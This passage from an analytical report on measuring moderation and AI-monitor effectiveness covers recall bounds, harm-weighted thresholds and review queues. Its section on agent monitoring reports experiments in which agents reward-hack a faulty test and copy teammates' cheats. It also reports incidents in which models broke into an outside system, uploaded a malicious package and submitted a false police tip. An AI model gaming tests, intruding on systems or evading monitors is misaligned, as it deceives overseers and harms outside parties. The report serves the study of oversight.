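The limit for r/politics is informative because recall is very low even under the generous assumption. The limit for r/legaladvice is much less informative because its moderators remove many comments for being off topic. If only a tenth of the removed comments were personal attacks, recall would be about 34%.

Most of the work in estimating prevalence is labeling. If one visible item in 1,000 is a violation, reviewers need to label about 96,000 random items to estimate that share to within a fifth of its value. Sorting items by risk before sampling cut the labeling work by 15% to 42% on the Reddit forums.

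A platform can also get an upper limit on recall without any sampling. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, use reports from users. If a monitor leaves an item up and the platform removes it after confirming a user's report, the monitor missed at least that item. With T correct removals by the monitor and C confirmed misses:

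recall ≤ T / (T + C)

In one example, a monitor removes 1 million items and the platform confirms 140,000 misses. Even if every removal was correct, recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%. If the platform has also reversed 47,000 of the removals on appeal, at most 953,000 were correct and the limit falls to 87.2%. In both cases, the monitor cannot meet a 95% recall target.

It doesn't matter that the people who report posts are unrepresentative. If few people report, C is small and the limit is higher than it could be, but it is still valid. The method does have other requirements:

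- T has to include every correct removal of the type of content in question, by any of the platform's systems. If the platform leaves some out, the limit is too low and may wrongly suggest a failure.
- Each confirmed miss must be a real one. If the platform removed an item because its rules had changed or new evidence had arrived, the monitor's first decision may have been correct. In the example, the 95% target would remain out of reach unless more than 62% of the confirmed misses were of this kind.
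- T has to be a maximum, not a best estimate. Suppose a monitor makes 100 removals, all correct, and misses five items, so its true recall is 95.2%. If an audit wrongly estimates that only 95 removals were correct, the formula gives a "limit" of 95%, which is below the true value.

The proactive rate is the number of items the platform found first, divided by that number plus the number that users reported first. If the proactive rate is 97%, the recall of the automated systems was probably at most about 97%. This limit is rough because the systems might have caught some of the reported items a few minutes later. Recall could also be far lower. If a platform finds 97,000 violating posts itself, removes 3,000 after reports and never finds another 200,000, its proactive rate is 97% but the recall of its automated systems is 32%.

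Reports can reveal low recall but can't establish high recall. If a platform made its reporting form harder to find, C would fall even if the monitor caught nothing more. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend describing a result that reveals no problem as "no contradiction detected". They also want platforms to commit to a recall target in advance. The EU's reporting template now includes the precision and recall of automated removals, but EU law doesn't require a target, so a platform can publish a low figure without missing one.

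## Monitoring AI agents when bad behaviour spreads between them

Prevalence measures harmful content that people see, but an AI agent can do harm that nobody sees. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks, such as writing software or filling in web forms, with little supervision. They increasingly work in teams and read one another's output, so a behavior can spread between them much as a video spreads between people. Reach here is the number of agents that copy the behavior, or the number of tasks in which they repeat it. In the formula for harm prevented (H), V becomes the harm from the first act and all its copies, and S is the share of that harm still to come when a deployment monitor acts.

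### How one cheat spreads through a team

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The experiments used about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test had the wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code tailored to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. A cheating agent wrote code that returned that wrong answer anyway. In teams, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. A script labeled code "accepted" or "rejected" based only on whether it passed the visible tests, so it rejected correct programs and accepted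 ones that cheated.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But 33% of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

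Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first cheat in the record causes most of the harm, so recall is a poor measure of how much harm a monitor prevents. Suppose a monitor keeps two of three cheats out of the record, for a recall of 67%. With gpt-4.1, cheating falls from 94% to 86%. The three cheats had raised cheating by 85 percentage points, so the monitor prevents about 9% of that increase. The same calculation gives 7% for gpt-5.6-luna and 20% for gpt-5.6-terra.

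Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code from six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and the submissions carried no labels. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

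The planted agent had only six neighbors, about 3% of the agents that could have copied it, so most of the 11% that cheated must have had another cause. Agents may have been reacting to honest neighbors whose code failed the faulty test. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty. Cheating also depended on the task, since all 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem in the networks followed the rule.

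The choice of model can matter more than any monitor. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites other research in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. About 80% of Vaid's agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, and all the agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test, so the percentages are weak evidence about other models and other kinds of work.

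### Catching a cheat after others have seen it

In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and decided whether to accept it. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats (99.4% recall). The rejected code stayed in the record, labeled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it (34%) went on to cheat. When a script labeled the code instead, most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected.

Vaid concludes in the abstract that rejection "offers little protection". That seems too strong for the reviewer experiment, where the 34% found with rejected cheats is far below the 94% found with accepted ones, though still far above the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid suggests that agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take it as permission and because it shows them a method that works. If the cheat is rejected, they no longer have that permission but can still see the method.

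Correcting the label later helped less. When the record included a line about an audit reversing the acceptance and penalizing the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. How much harm this prevented depends on how many agents would have cheated without seeing another agent cheat. That share was 4% in one of Vaid's team experiments and 44% in another, so the reversal prevented between 30% and 54% of the additional cheating.

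On social media, a fake video does most of its harm when people watch it. An agent that reads a cheat does no harm until it submits a copy, and this delay makes S easy to overestimate. Suppose 200 agents would eventually read a cheat and half of them would copy it. When the monitor finds the cheat, 120 agents have read it. Of these, 40 have finished their work, 20 of them by cheating, and 80 are still working. An evaluator who counts the copies submitted so far would see 20 of an eventual 100 and set S at 80%. But if the monitor only deletes the cheat, about 40 of the 80 agents still working will copy it anyway. Deletion prevents only the 40 copies that later readers would have made, so S is 40%. To reach 80%, the monitor must also stop the 80 agents still working, or check their work before accepting it. It must also remove the copies already submitted, because each one can lead to more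 copying, as in the branching model of hashtags.

Restarting those agents might work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem later in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% did. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap nearly disappeared (39% compared with 32%). This suggests that most of the influence stayed in the conversation, though Vaid did not test whether a restart stops agents from cheating on the original problem.

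A monitor can also warn the other agents, but the warning has to come early. When the cheat carried no label, an honest agent's message in the team chat cut cheating from 64% to 21%. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The placement of the warning also mattered. When an honest agent left a note in the record that it had stopped and reported the problem, 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note.

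### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A deployment monitor avoids these difficulties if it acts before anything reaches another agent or the outside world. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes such a monitor in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. During testing, a classifier looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call (the command an agent uses to operate other software) before it runs, then ends the task and alerts a human. S is 1 for any action the monitor blocks, as with an output filter.

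Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of past evaluations. In this kind of review, reviewers can take more time, compare many cases and look for problems that nobody had anticipated, but the action has already taken effect and they may not have all the transcripts. SecurityWeek reports that a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents from cybersecurity tests. The scan did not cover a separate batch, which Anthropic found in August 2026. That batch contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organization's system. The monitor's recall on the unscanned batch was zero, however well it performed on the other transcripts.

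The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* shows how much material such a review can involve and why an evaluator should distinguish repetition from spread. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website in four separate runs, but Anthropic found that every incident involved a single Claude instance that made no attempt to coordinate with other agents. Copies of one model can independently make the same mistake when they face the same faulty setup. In this case, the setup had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Fixing that connection, rather than separating the agents from one another, would have prevented the repeated attacks.

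### Scoring false alarms, detection and delay

A monitor that watches an agent work has to decide at each step whether to raise an alarm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, studied this problem for single models rather than teams. Their simplest monitor receives a safety score after each step and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. They judge monitors by three measures:

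- The false alarm rate is the share of safe sequences that the monitor flags at any step. It is the false positive rate, with a whole sequence counted as one item.
- Power is the share of unsafe sequences that it flags, which is recall.
- Detection delay is the average fraction of a sequence's steps completed before a correct alarm. An alarm at step 30 of 100 has a delay of 0.3.

Counting whole sequences matters because a long task gives the monitor many chances to be wrong. A monitor with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step would interrupt 63% of harmless 100-step tasks.

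Detection delay is averaged only over the sequences a monitor catches, so it can make a better monitor look worse. Suppose monitor A catches 50 of 100 unsafe sequences, each after 10% of the steps. Monitor B catches the same 50 equally early and another 40 after 80% of the steps. B is better, but its average delay is 0.41, compared with 0.10 for A. Multiplying power by 1 minus the average delay corrects this, giving 0.45 for A and 0.53 for B. If harm builds up evenly over the steps, this product equals recall times average S.

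The choice is less obvious when a monitor is faster but catches less. In tests on mathematical problems, Schirmer and colleagues found that simple threshold monitors flagged wrong solutions after about half of the steps, while more complex monitors caught more of them but much later. On conversations in which testers tried to get harmful answers from a model, power depended heavily on the quality of the safety score. It stayed below 0.8 with a general-purpose safety classifier, but came close to 1 on another dataset with a classifier trained to detect harm as the text appeared.

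Harm from agents rarely builds up evenly. An agent might read files for 95 steps and delete a database at step 96. An alarm at step 95 would prevent all of the damage and one at step 97 would prevent none, but their detection delays are nearly the same, at 0.95 and 0.97. Detection delay is also measured from the start of the sequence, not from the moment something went wrong, because each sequence has only one label, safe or unsafe. In a team like Vaid's, the key moment is when a submission enters the shared record. An evaluator should therefore report the share of alarms raised before that moment and, for each later alarm, how many agents had already read the submission.

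### A false tip that went no further

A very long delay can also do little harm. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages for Anthropic. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form saying it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to them.

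Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms as one of four kinds of misbehavior, and describes the cases found so far as having "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for the false tip, since no other agent copied it and no detective acted on it. But in Vaid's teams, a cheat could influence most of the agents by the next round. Ranking by delay alone would make the false tip a far worse monitoring failure than those cheats.

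The small harm is no credit to Anthropic's monitoring, however. Something on the receiving end had already marked the tip as spam, so there was almost nothing left for Anthropic to prevent. If the tip had got through, a single reader could have been enough to send an investigation in the wrong direction. Delay also gives a fault time to recur. Suppose one false tip in 20 reaches a detective and wastes 40 hours. Each tip then costs two hours on average, and a model that submitted one a day for 81 days would waste about 160 hours without any spread between agents. (These numbers are invented, and Anthropic reported only one such tip.)

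### Logging, pausing and rolling back

Teams of AI agents differ from social media in several ways that favor the monitor. A platform loses track of a video once someone saves it and posts it elsewhere, but a developer that runs a closed team of agents can log every file each agent opens and so find out exactly which agents read a cheat and when. The developer can then get S from these records instead of forecasting it.

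The developer can also pause the agents. Holding every submission out of the shared record until a check is complete would slow the work, but the delay would be less of a problem than on a social platform, where users mind waiting. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see and so can't tailor their code to.

If a cheat gets through anyway, the developer may be able to restore the record and restart the affected agents from a point before they read the cheat, which nobody can do for people who have watched a video. This is a reasonable inference, but it is untested, since Vaid leaves for future research whether removing a rejected cheat from the record stops the spread. A developer also cannot undo what happened outside its own systems. In one of the cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI,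 a public library of Python software. Restarting the model would not remove the package from the computers of people who had downloaded it.

The harm a safeguard prevents is also easier to measure with agents, because an evaluator can run the same team with and without the safeguard. In Vaid's networks, 30% of agents cheated in the last round when honest agents stayed silent, and 12% cheated when honest agents posted warnings. The warnings prevented 60% of the cheating in that round, counting both cheating copied from other agents and any that was not. An evaluator could test a monitor in the same way, using simulated tasks in which cheating harms nobody.

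## Setting thresholds and review order by the harm still to come

An operator can often make a monitor more effective without improving its classifier, by changing how sure the monitor must be before it acts on an item and which items human reviewers see first. If the aim is to prevent harm, both settings should depend on how much harm an item would still do and how likely it is to break the rules.

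### When to act on an item

The rule for a single item needs three numbers:

- p is the probability that the item is harmful.
- h is the harm still to come if it is harmful and nobody acts. In the formula for harm prevented, this is V × S.
- c is the cost of blocking the item if it is harmless, in the same units as h.

Blocking the item prevents h with probability p and costs c with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost:

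p × h > (1 − p) × c

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > c / (c + h)

This follows the general principle in Elkan's (2001) *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* of choosing the option with the lowest expected loss. Many monitors use one threshold for everything, which makes sense only if h and c are about the same for every item.

Suppose each view of a harmful item does one unit of harm, and a wrongful block is as bad as 1,000 such views. (That price is invented.)

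| Views still to come | Threshold | Wrongful blocks per correct block, for items right at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The monitor should block the item with 100 views to come only if the probability that it is harmful is at least 91%, but it should block the item with a million views to come if that probability is at least 0.1%. The threshold rises as an item ages. If the million-view item has already had 99% of its views, only 10,000 are still to come and the threshold is 9%.

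An operator's threshold implies how much harm it treats as equal to one wrongful block, even if it has never chosen a figure. If the operator acts at a threshold t, and h is the harm still to come from a harmful post, that figure is c = h × t/(1 − t). For example, a platform that removes posts only when it is 90% sure they are harmful, and whose posts would typically get 1,000 more views, is treating one wrongful removal as equal to 9,000 harmful views.

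A developer's output filter usually can't tell which images will spread, so its thresholds have to be based on the average harm for each type of content. If 999 of 1,000 harmful images would get 100 views each and one would get a million, the average is about 1,100 views. That gives a threshold of 48%, compared with 91% for a typical image that gets 100 views. A developer that also runs a feed can set stricter thresholds for content that is likely to reach more people. OpenAI did a simple version of this by applying stricter thresholds to videos that surfaced in Sora's feed.

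### Counting the audience that a wrongful block takes away

Few platforms would accept 1,000 wrongful blocks for each correct one. That ratio in the table follows from the assumption that every wrongful block does the same harm. In practice, blocking a harmless post that a million people would have read is worse than blocking one that 100 would have read.

Suppose a wrongful block costs 1,000 units plus 0.2 for each view the post loses. The threshold for the item with 100 views to come barely changes, but for the item with a million it rises from 0.1% to 17%. Without the fixed 1,000 units, the cost would be proportional to the lost views, so reach would cancel out and the threshold would be 17% for every item.

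A platform should therefore lower the threshold as the audience grows only if the harm from the content grows faster than the harm from wrongly blocking it. That is plausible for a sexual picture of a private individual, since strangers lose little if a platform wrongly blocks a lawful one. It is much less clear for a news story about a candidate, because readers may lose as much from the removal of a true story as from seeing a false one.

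### Scores and probabilities

The rule works only if the monitor's scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 20% of the items with a score of 0.2 are harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) compared ways to correct the scores of AI models that screen prompts and responses. Contextual calibration, which estimates a model's bias by giving it an input with no content, such as a single space, worked best for prompts. Temperature scaling, which makes all scores more or less confident by the same factor, worked better for responses. An operator that screens both may need a different correction for each.

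Very low thresholds are the hardest to check. Reviewers would have to label about 10,000 items with a score of 0.001 to find ten harmful ones.

Fixed thresholds also discard information in the scores. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined the automated rules of the social network Bluesky, which compare classifier scores with hard-coded thresholds. Some harmful posts scored just below a threshold, and the system treated them the same as posts that scored 0.10. A lower threshold for posts with a large expected audience would catch the near misses that matter most. Other harmful posts had near-perfect scores in categories Bluesky had no rule for, so changing the thresholds would not catch them.

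### How Meta orders posts for review

Large platforms leave many doubtful cases to people. Halevy and colleagues recommend that classifiers favor recall and that reviewers make the final decision. Reviewers can reject most false positives, so c matters less at this stage, and the main constraint is reviewers' time. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 15,000 reviewers examined more than 2 million items a day for Meta in December 2021.

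Meta says that it decides what they see first by considering severity, how quickly people are sharing the content, and how likely it is to break the rules. Avadhanula and colleagues describe the measure behind this, called integrity value:

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

The constant keeps severe posts with small audiences from sinking to the bottom of the list. Suppose a spam post will get 100,000 more views and has a severity of 1, while a threat will get 50 and has a severity of 100. Without the constant, the spam scores 100,000 and the threat 5,000. With a constant of 1,000, the spam scores 101,000 and the threat 105,000, so a reviewer sees the threat first. (Meta has not published its constant or its severities.)

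The system works in four steps:

1. Many separate risk models score each post, for instance for nudity or hate speech. Some are simple rules that staff write in a hurry, such as one that looked for racist uses of emojis in discussions of football.
2. The system rescales these scores into a predicted severity, using reviewers' recent decisions to learn how far to trust each model. It updates the scaling every five minutes, and gives the benefit of the doubt to models it knows little about so that reviewers test them.
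3. A self-exciting model, the same general type that Schneider and Rizoiu used for hashtags, forecasts the post's future views. Haimovich and colleagues built theirs so that the platform can ask for a forecast at any time and over any period.
4. The system ranks posts by how fast their integrity value is changing, not by the total.

The last step matters when one post will get 10,000 views spread evenly over a month and another will get 5,000 in the next hour. Although the first post has more views to come, delaying its review by an hour would allow only about 14 of them.

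In a live test in August 2021, this system achieved 13% more integrity value than Meta's previous one with the same number of reviewers. The 95% confidence interval for that gain is 0.9% to 25.2%, so the true gain could be very small. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old system would have needed about 780,000 more hours of reviewers' time a year to match the new one. The test compared two ways of predicting which posts break the rules, so it doesn't show how much Meta gains by taking future views into account. Integrity value is also based on forecasts, so a 13% gain in it doesn't necessarily mean 13% more harm prevented.

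### How a longer queue delays every post

When a platform sends more posts to reviewers to prevent more harm, the other posts wait longer. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook used to test such changes before making them. The simulator replays past review jobs along with the reviewers' schedules and each post's view history. In one example, a proposed reassignment of work raised the share of time that reviewers were busy from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision rose from 189 to 1,343 seconds.

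The threshold for review should therefore depend on how busy the reviewers are. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes an algorithm that sends a post to a reviewer only if the expected loss from letting the AI decide outweighs the delay that the review would impose on other posts. The algorithm estimates this delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so it sends fewer posts to review when the queue is long. It also prioritizes posts whose harm is hard to predict, even if their average score isn't borderline, because a reviewer is most likely to change the outcome for those posts. In simulations, it did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue. However, the model leaves out virality, because it assumes that a post does the same harm in every period. It also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes.

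### When waiting beats reviewing at once

Sometimes a platform can prevent more harm by waiting to review a post until its audience becomes clearer. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one text post and one video arrive each period, and reviewers have time for only one post per period.

- Each text post does 2 units of harm per period for five periods, or 10 in total.
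- Each video does 3 units in its first period. Half of the videos then do no more harm, and the other half do 6 units in each of the next four periods, for a total of 27.

A new video is doing more harm than a new text post (3 units against 2) and has more harm to come on average (15 against 10). If reviewers rank by either measure, they always take the new video and never reach the text posts, which then do 10 units of harm per period.

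Suppose the reviewers instead wait one period to see whether each video takes off, then review it if it does and a new text post if it doesn't. Every video does 3 units of harm during the wait, and half of the text posts do their full 10, so the average is 3 + 5 = 8 units per period. Waiting reduces the harm by a fifth because reviewers no longer spend time on videos that have already stopped spreading.

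This result holds only if little harm occurs during the wait. If videos did 6 units of harm in their first period instead of 3, waiting would result in 11 units of harm per period, and reviewing at once would be better. Waiting is also a poor choice for intimate images if people who know the victim are among the first to see them.

Gocmen and colleagues turned this idea into a ranking rule that a platform could use:

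priority = probability of violation × (views in the last period + forecast of remaining views, up to a cap)

They compared it with three existing rules, which rank posts by the probability of violation alone (used at LinkedIn), by that probability times recent views (used at Meta), or by that probability times predicted remaining views. The simulation used the daily view counts of 14,041 YouTube videos and gave each video a random probability of violation. Reviewers could examine between 1% and 20% of the queue.

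The new rule led to at least 3.6% fewer views of violating videos than the existing rules. It could also use 11% to 20% fewer reviews and still match the results of the two rules that use views. This saving is larger than the drop in views, probably because reviewers take the most valuable cases first, so the last tenth of their work prevents relatively few views. These gains are modest and come from a simulation in which harmful videos spread like any others. They were smaller in a version designed to resemble online advertising.

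### Finding harmful items through their audience

All these rules need an estimate of p, which usually comes from a classifier that examines the content. In *Consumption-based approaches in proactive detection for content moderation*, Elisha and Pougué-Biyong (2024) instead use a network built from records of who consumed what. Under their method, developed at Spotify and the University of Oxford, an item moves up the list for human review if people who played a known violating item also tend to play it. One of their two ranking techniques, label propagation, passes labels from known items to their neighbors in the network.

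In tests with professional reviewers on a live service, the approach found violating items more effectively than a standard recommendation method. It found items with both small and large audiences. It needs no data about the content, so it might catch items whose wording or imagery fools a classifier. But it can't work until an item has an audience, so some of the harm has already happened. It is therefore better suited to recordings that people play for years than to videos that peak within hours.

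### Slowing a post while it waits for review

Slowing a post's spread until a reviewer has seen it prevents less harm than removal, but a mistake costs less too. Suppose an item has 10,000 harmful views to come if it is harmful, and a wrongful removal costs 1,000 units. Slowing the item prevents 80% of the harm, and doing so wrongly costs only 100 units. (All four numbers are invented.) The best action then depends on p:

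- Below about 1%, the platform should do nothing.
- Between 1% and 31%, it should slow the item.
- Above 31%, it should remove it.

If removal were the only option, the platform should remove items at 9% or above. A milder measure spares harmless items between 9% and 31% from removal, and lets the platform act on harmful items between 1% and 9%.

The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation* proposes a "circuit breaker" of this kind, named after the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. A platform would slow any post whose views or shares were multiplying very fast. Reviewers would then remove it or let it spread normally. Under a similar policy, Meta may limit posts that spread unexpectedly widely, especially outside the poster's own country, until the poster verifies their identity or a reviewer checks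 the post.

Ofcom's crisis measures took effect in the UK on November 2, 2026. According to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, services covered by the measures should have a written plan for serious threats to public safety linked to a sharp rise in illegal or harmful content.

### Does this penalize popular lawful speech?

If thresholds fall as reach rises, a lawful post is more likely to face intervention because many people want to see it. Suppose 1,000 posts are about to go viral and each has a 2% chance of being harmful. Slowing all of them would affect about 980 lawful posts to limit about 20 harmful ones. The burden would also fall unevenly. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, as writing that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules. Satire and angry political argument could therefore attract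 both large audiences and high risk scores.

The best-known early use of such a tool shows the danger. In October 2020, Facebook slowed the spread of a news story about Joe Biden's son while it checked the story's accuracy. Fortune (2020) called the story "most likely fake" and the tool a common-sense way to fight false news. Major newspapers later authenticated some of the emails behind the story. Facebook limited the story's reach in the last weeks of a presidential election, when even a few days' delay could matter a great deal to voters.

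Counting the lost audience in c partly addresses this by raising the threshold for popular posts. A platform can also require a quick human decision before doing more than slowing a post's spread, and automatically stop slowing it if nobody reviews it in time. Evaluators can weight false positives by views as well, since a monitor that wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless posts could still block 5% of harmless viewing.

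Another option is to build proportionality into the rule. Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, simulated a moderator that chooses its actions by regularly comparing the state of a platform with a set of targets. The moderator is penalized when an action is too harsh or too mild for the violation, and the penalty grows with the square of the mismatch. It used severe measures more selectively than the alternatives, and the platform recovered better after a surge of harmful content. But the penalty depends on judging each violation correctly, so it protects people who break minor rules more than people wrongly accused of breaking serious ones.

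### Small communities and single victims

Ranking by reach can also neglect people harmed by posts with small audiences. A post inciting violence in a language with 5,000 speakers can reach all of them and still rank below a mildly offensive English post with 100,000 views. Reviewers may never see the post inciting violence. According to VentureBeat, Facebook product manager Ryan Barnes told reporters that the company expected to rely more on automation for less severe violations, especially those that weren't viral.

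The constant in integrity value is one safeguard, and considering severity is another. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* counts posts that could lead to offline harm, such as those about terrorism and suicide, among the most important cases, along with viral posts. But these safeguards work only if the platform recognizes the severity. A fake picture that is ruining a woman's life may get a low score because it looks like an ordinary beach photograph.

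A platform can also reserve reviewers for particular groups of posts. Makhijani and colleagues explain that Facebook sorts jobs into queues by language, region and type of violation, so a post in a small language need not compete directly with English ones. How well this works depends on how many reviewers the company hires for that language. They found that ranking queues strictly could leave the lowest ones without reviewers. In their simulation, strict ranking achieved more when reviewers were scarce, but reserving 40% of the work for a lower-priority group achieved more once there were enough reviewers. Reserving reviewers for smaller groups may therefore worsen the overall result only when reviewers are scarce.

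Ofcom, the British regulator, also treats reach as insufficient on its own. Under its draft consolidated code of June 2026, large or high-risk services should consider severity, the likelihood of illegality and how many people might see a post when they decide what to review first. For intimate images found by hash matching, its draft amendments tell services to consider the harm to the people depicted as well as to viewers, and the effect of a wrong decision. For this kind of content, a platform could drop the view forecast and act on every credible request from a victim.

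### Forecasting errors and evasion

Forecasts are least reliable for the most viral items, where they matter most. In the YouTube simulation, a typical forecast of a video's remaining views was off by about 1.9 million. When Gocmen and colleagues capped the target at 9.9 million views, the typical error fell to about 0.4 million. Some of that improvement is automatic, because capped numbers vary less. But the cap loses little that a reviewer needs, since a suspicious video belongs near the top of the list whether it has 10 million or 100 million views to come. A low forecast for a video that then goes viral does more damage, and the remedy is to update forecasts often. Even so, a version of the rule given the actual future views did far better than the one that relied on forecasts.

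Platforms also learn to forecast mostly from harmless posts, because removing a harmful post ends its view history before anyone can see how far it would have spread. If harmful posts spread further than harmless ones, h will be too low for all the harmful posts.

Attackers can also exploit a cut-off. If a platform reviews only posts with more than 10,000 expected views, someone can post 200 versions of a video that get 5,000 views each. Together they reach a million views, and no reviewer sees any of them. The deepfake network that Steel documented shows that this is realistic. Whether or not its operators meant to exploit a cut-off, they built a large total audience from thousands of videos whose average audience was modest.

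The remedy is to forecast reach for a group of related posts instead of for each file. A platform can add up the expected views of matching copies, of videos that tell the same story, or of posts from accounts that appear to work together, and apply the threshold to the total. Attackers will try to make their copies look unrelated, so some groups will go undetected. A platform can also send reviewers a random sample of low-reach posts, so that even a post with a very small audience might be reviewed.

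## A harm-weighted evaluation, step by step

An operator that sets thresholds by expected harm still has to check how much harm its monitors prevented. The procedure below is a proposal, not an established standard. It combines existing measures, including recall, leak rates, prevalence and prevented dissemination, so that a developer, a platform or an outside auditor can report them together.

1. List the kinds of harm and decide how each depends on views. For example, weight deceptive videos by views and severity, intimate images by who sees them, and dangerous instructions by severity alone. These harms have no common unit, so score each kind separately.
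2. Draw two samples. A random sample of requests, including blocked ones, shows how often the system makes harmful outputs and how many get through. A random sample of views on the platforms where outputs spread shows what people saw.
3. Label both samples without telling the labelers what the monitor decided.
4. Estimate how many views each harmful output would have had without the monitor.
5. Record when the monitor acted, counting from publication, and how many views the output and its copies had by then.
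6. Calculate the scores.
7. State the uncertainty.
8. Publish the scores next to ordinary recall and the false positive rate, with a description of the samples.

Retries can distort the request sample. Suppose a user asks nine times for a fake nude of a former colleague, and the filter blocks eight requests and passes the ninth. If each request counts separately, recall is 89%, but the filter has prevented nothing because the user now has the picture. To calculate harm prevented, an evaluator should treat the nine requests as one successful attempt.

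Labeling is difficult even for specialists. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) had pairs of experienced researchers judge whether social media posts were AI-generated or otherwise synthetic, and whether they were deepfakes. The pairs agreed on 79% to 98% of posts, depending on the question. Corrected for chance, their agreement was between 0.59 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect. One wrong label on a viral item can change the overall result, so several experts should label the outputs with the largest reach. At Pinterest, when measured prevalence jumps, Dobi and colleagues send the violations that most influence the estimate to policy experts before accepting the change as real. They also check their labeling model on items drawn with the same probabilities as the main sample, since the model may make more mistakes on popular items than on a convenient test set.

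An evaluator should report sampling error and uncertainty about reach as separate ranges, because a larger sample narrows only the sampling error. A sample can also miss the most viral outputs, so the evaluator should check the most-viewed ones directly and report the results with and without the largest one.

### The scorecard

For each harmful output, r is its reach if no monitor acted, w is the number of views it actually received, and V is the harm it would have done. As in the formula for harm prevented (H), D is 1 if the monitor caught the output and 0 if it missed it, and S is the remaining share. Σ is the sum over all harmful outputs.

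| Score | Formula | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate | harmful outputs that reached users / requests | Output filters |
| Reach-weighted recall | Σ(r × D) / Σr | Both |
| Harm prevented (H) | Σ(V × D × S) / ΣV | Both |
| Remaining share at action | Σ(V × D × S) / Σ(V × D) | Deployment monitors |
| Largest single miss | largest value of V × (1 − D × S) / ΣV | Both |
| Violating views after release | Σw | Deployment monitors |
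| Wrongful blocks | harmless outputs blocked / all harmless outputs | Both |

The remaining share is always 1 for an output filter, so only deployment monitors need to report it. If every view does equal harm, a filter's reach-weighted recall equals its H. For a deployment monitor, H is reach-weighted recall multiplied by the remaining share at action, so reporting all three shows whether misses or delay lower H more.

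The largest single miss includes harm done before a late catch. If a monitor removes a video after 90% of its viewing is over, most of the harm has already happened. Recall still counts the removal as a success, but this score includes the harm from that 90%.

Developers can measure leak rates before release, but they usually need a platform's help to count violating views afterward. For dangerous instructions, an evaluator can replace r with severity in the formula for reach-weighted recall and leave out the count of views.

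### A filter followed by a later monitor

Suppose a system handles a million requests, each producing one output, and 10,000 of the outputs are harmful. Each harmful output would get 1,000 views if nobody acted, for a total of 10 million. An output filter stops 90% of the harmful outputs before release. A deployment monitor finds 80% of the rest six hours after publication. Then:

combined recall = 90% + 10% × 80% = 98%

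H = 90% + 10% × 80% × S

The table uses exponential decay and the half-lives quoted earlier for Facebook (105 minutes) and Instagram (20 hours). Both half-lives are rough, but they show how much the table's results depend on how quickly people view content.
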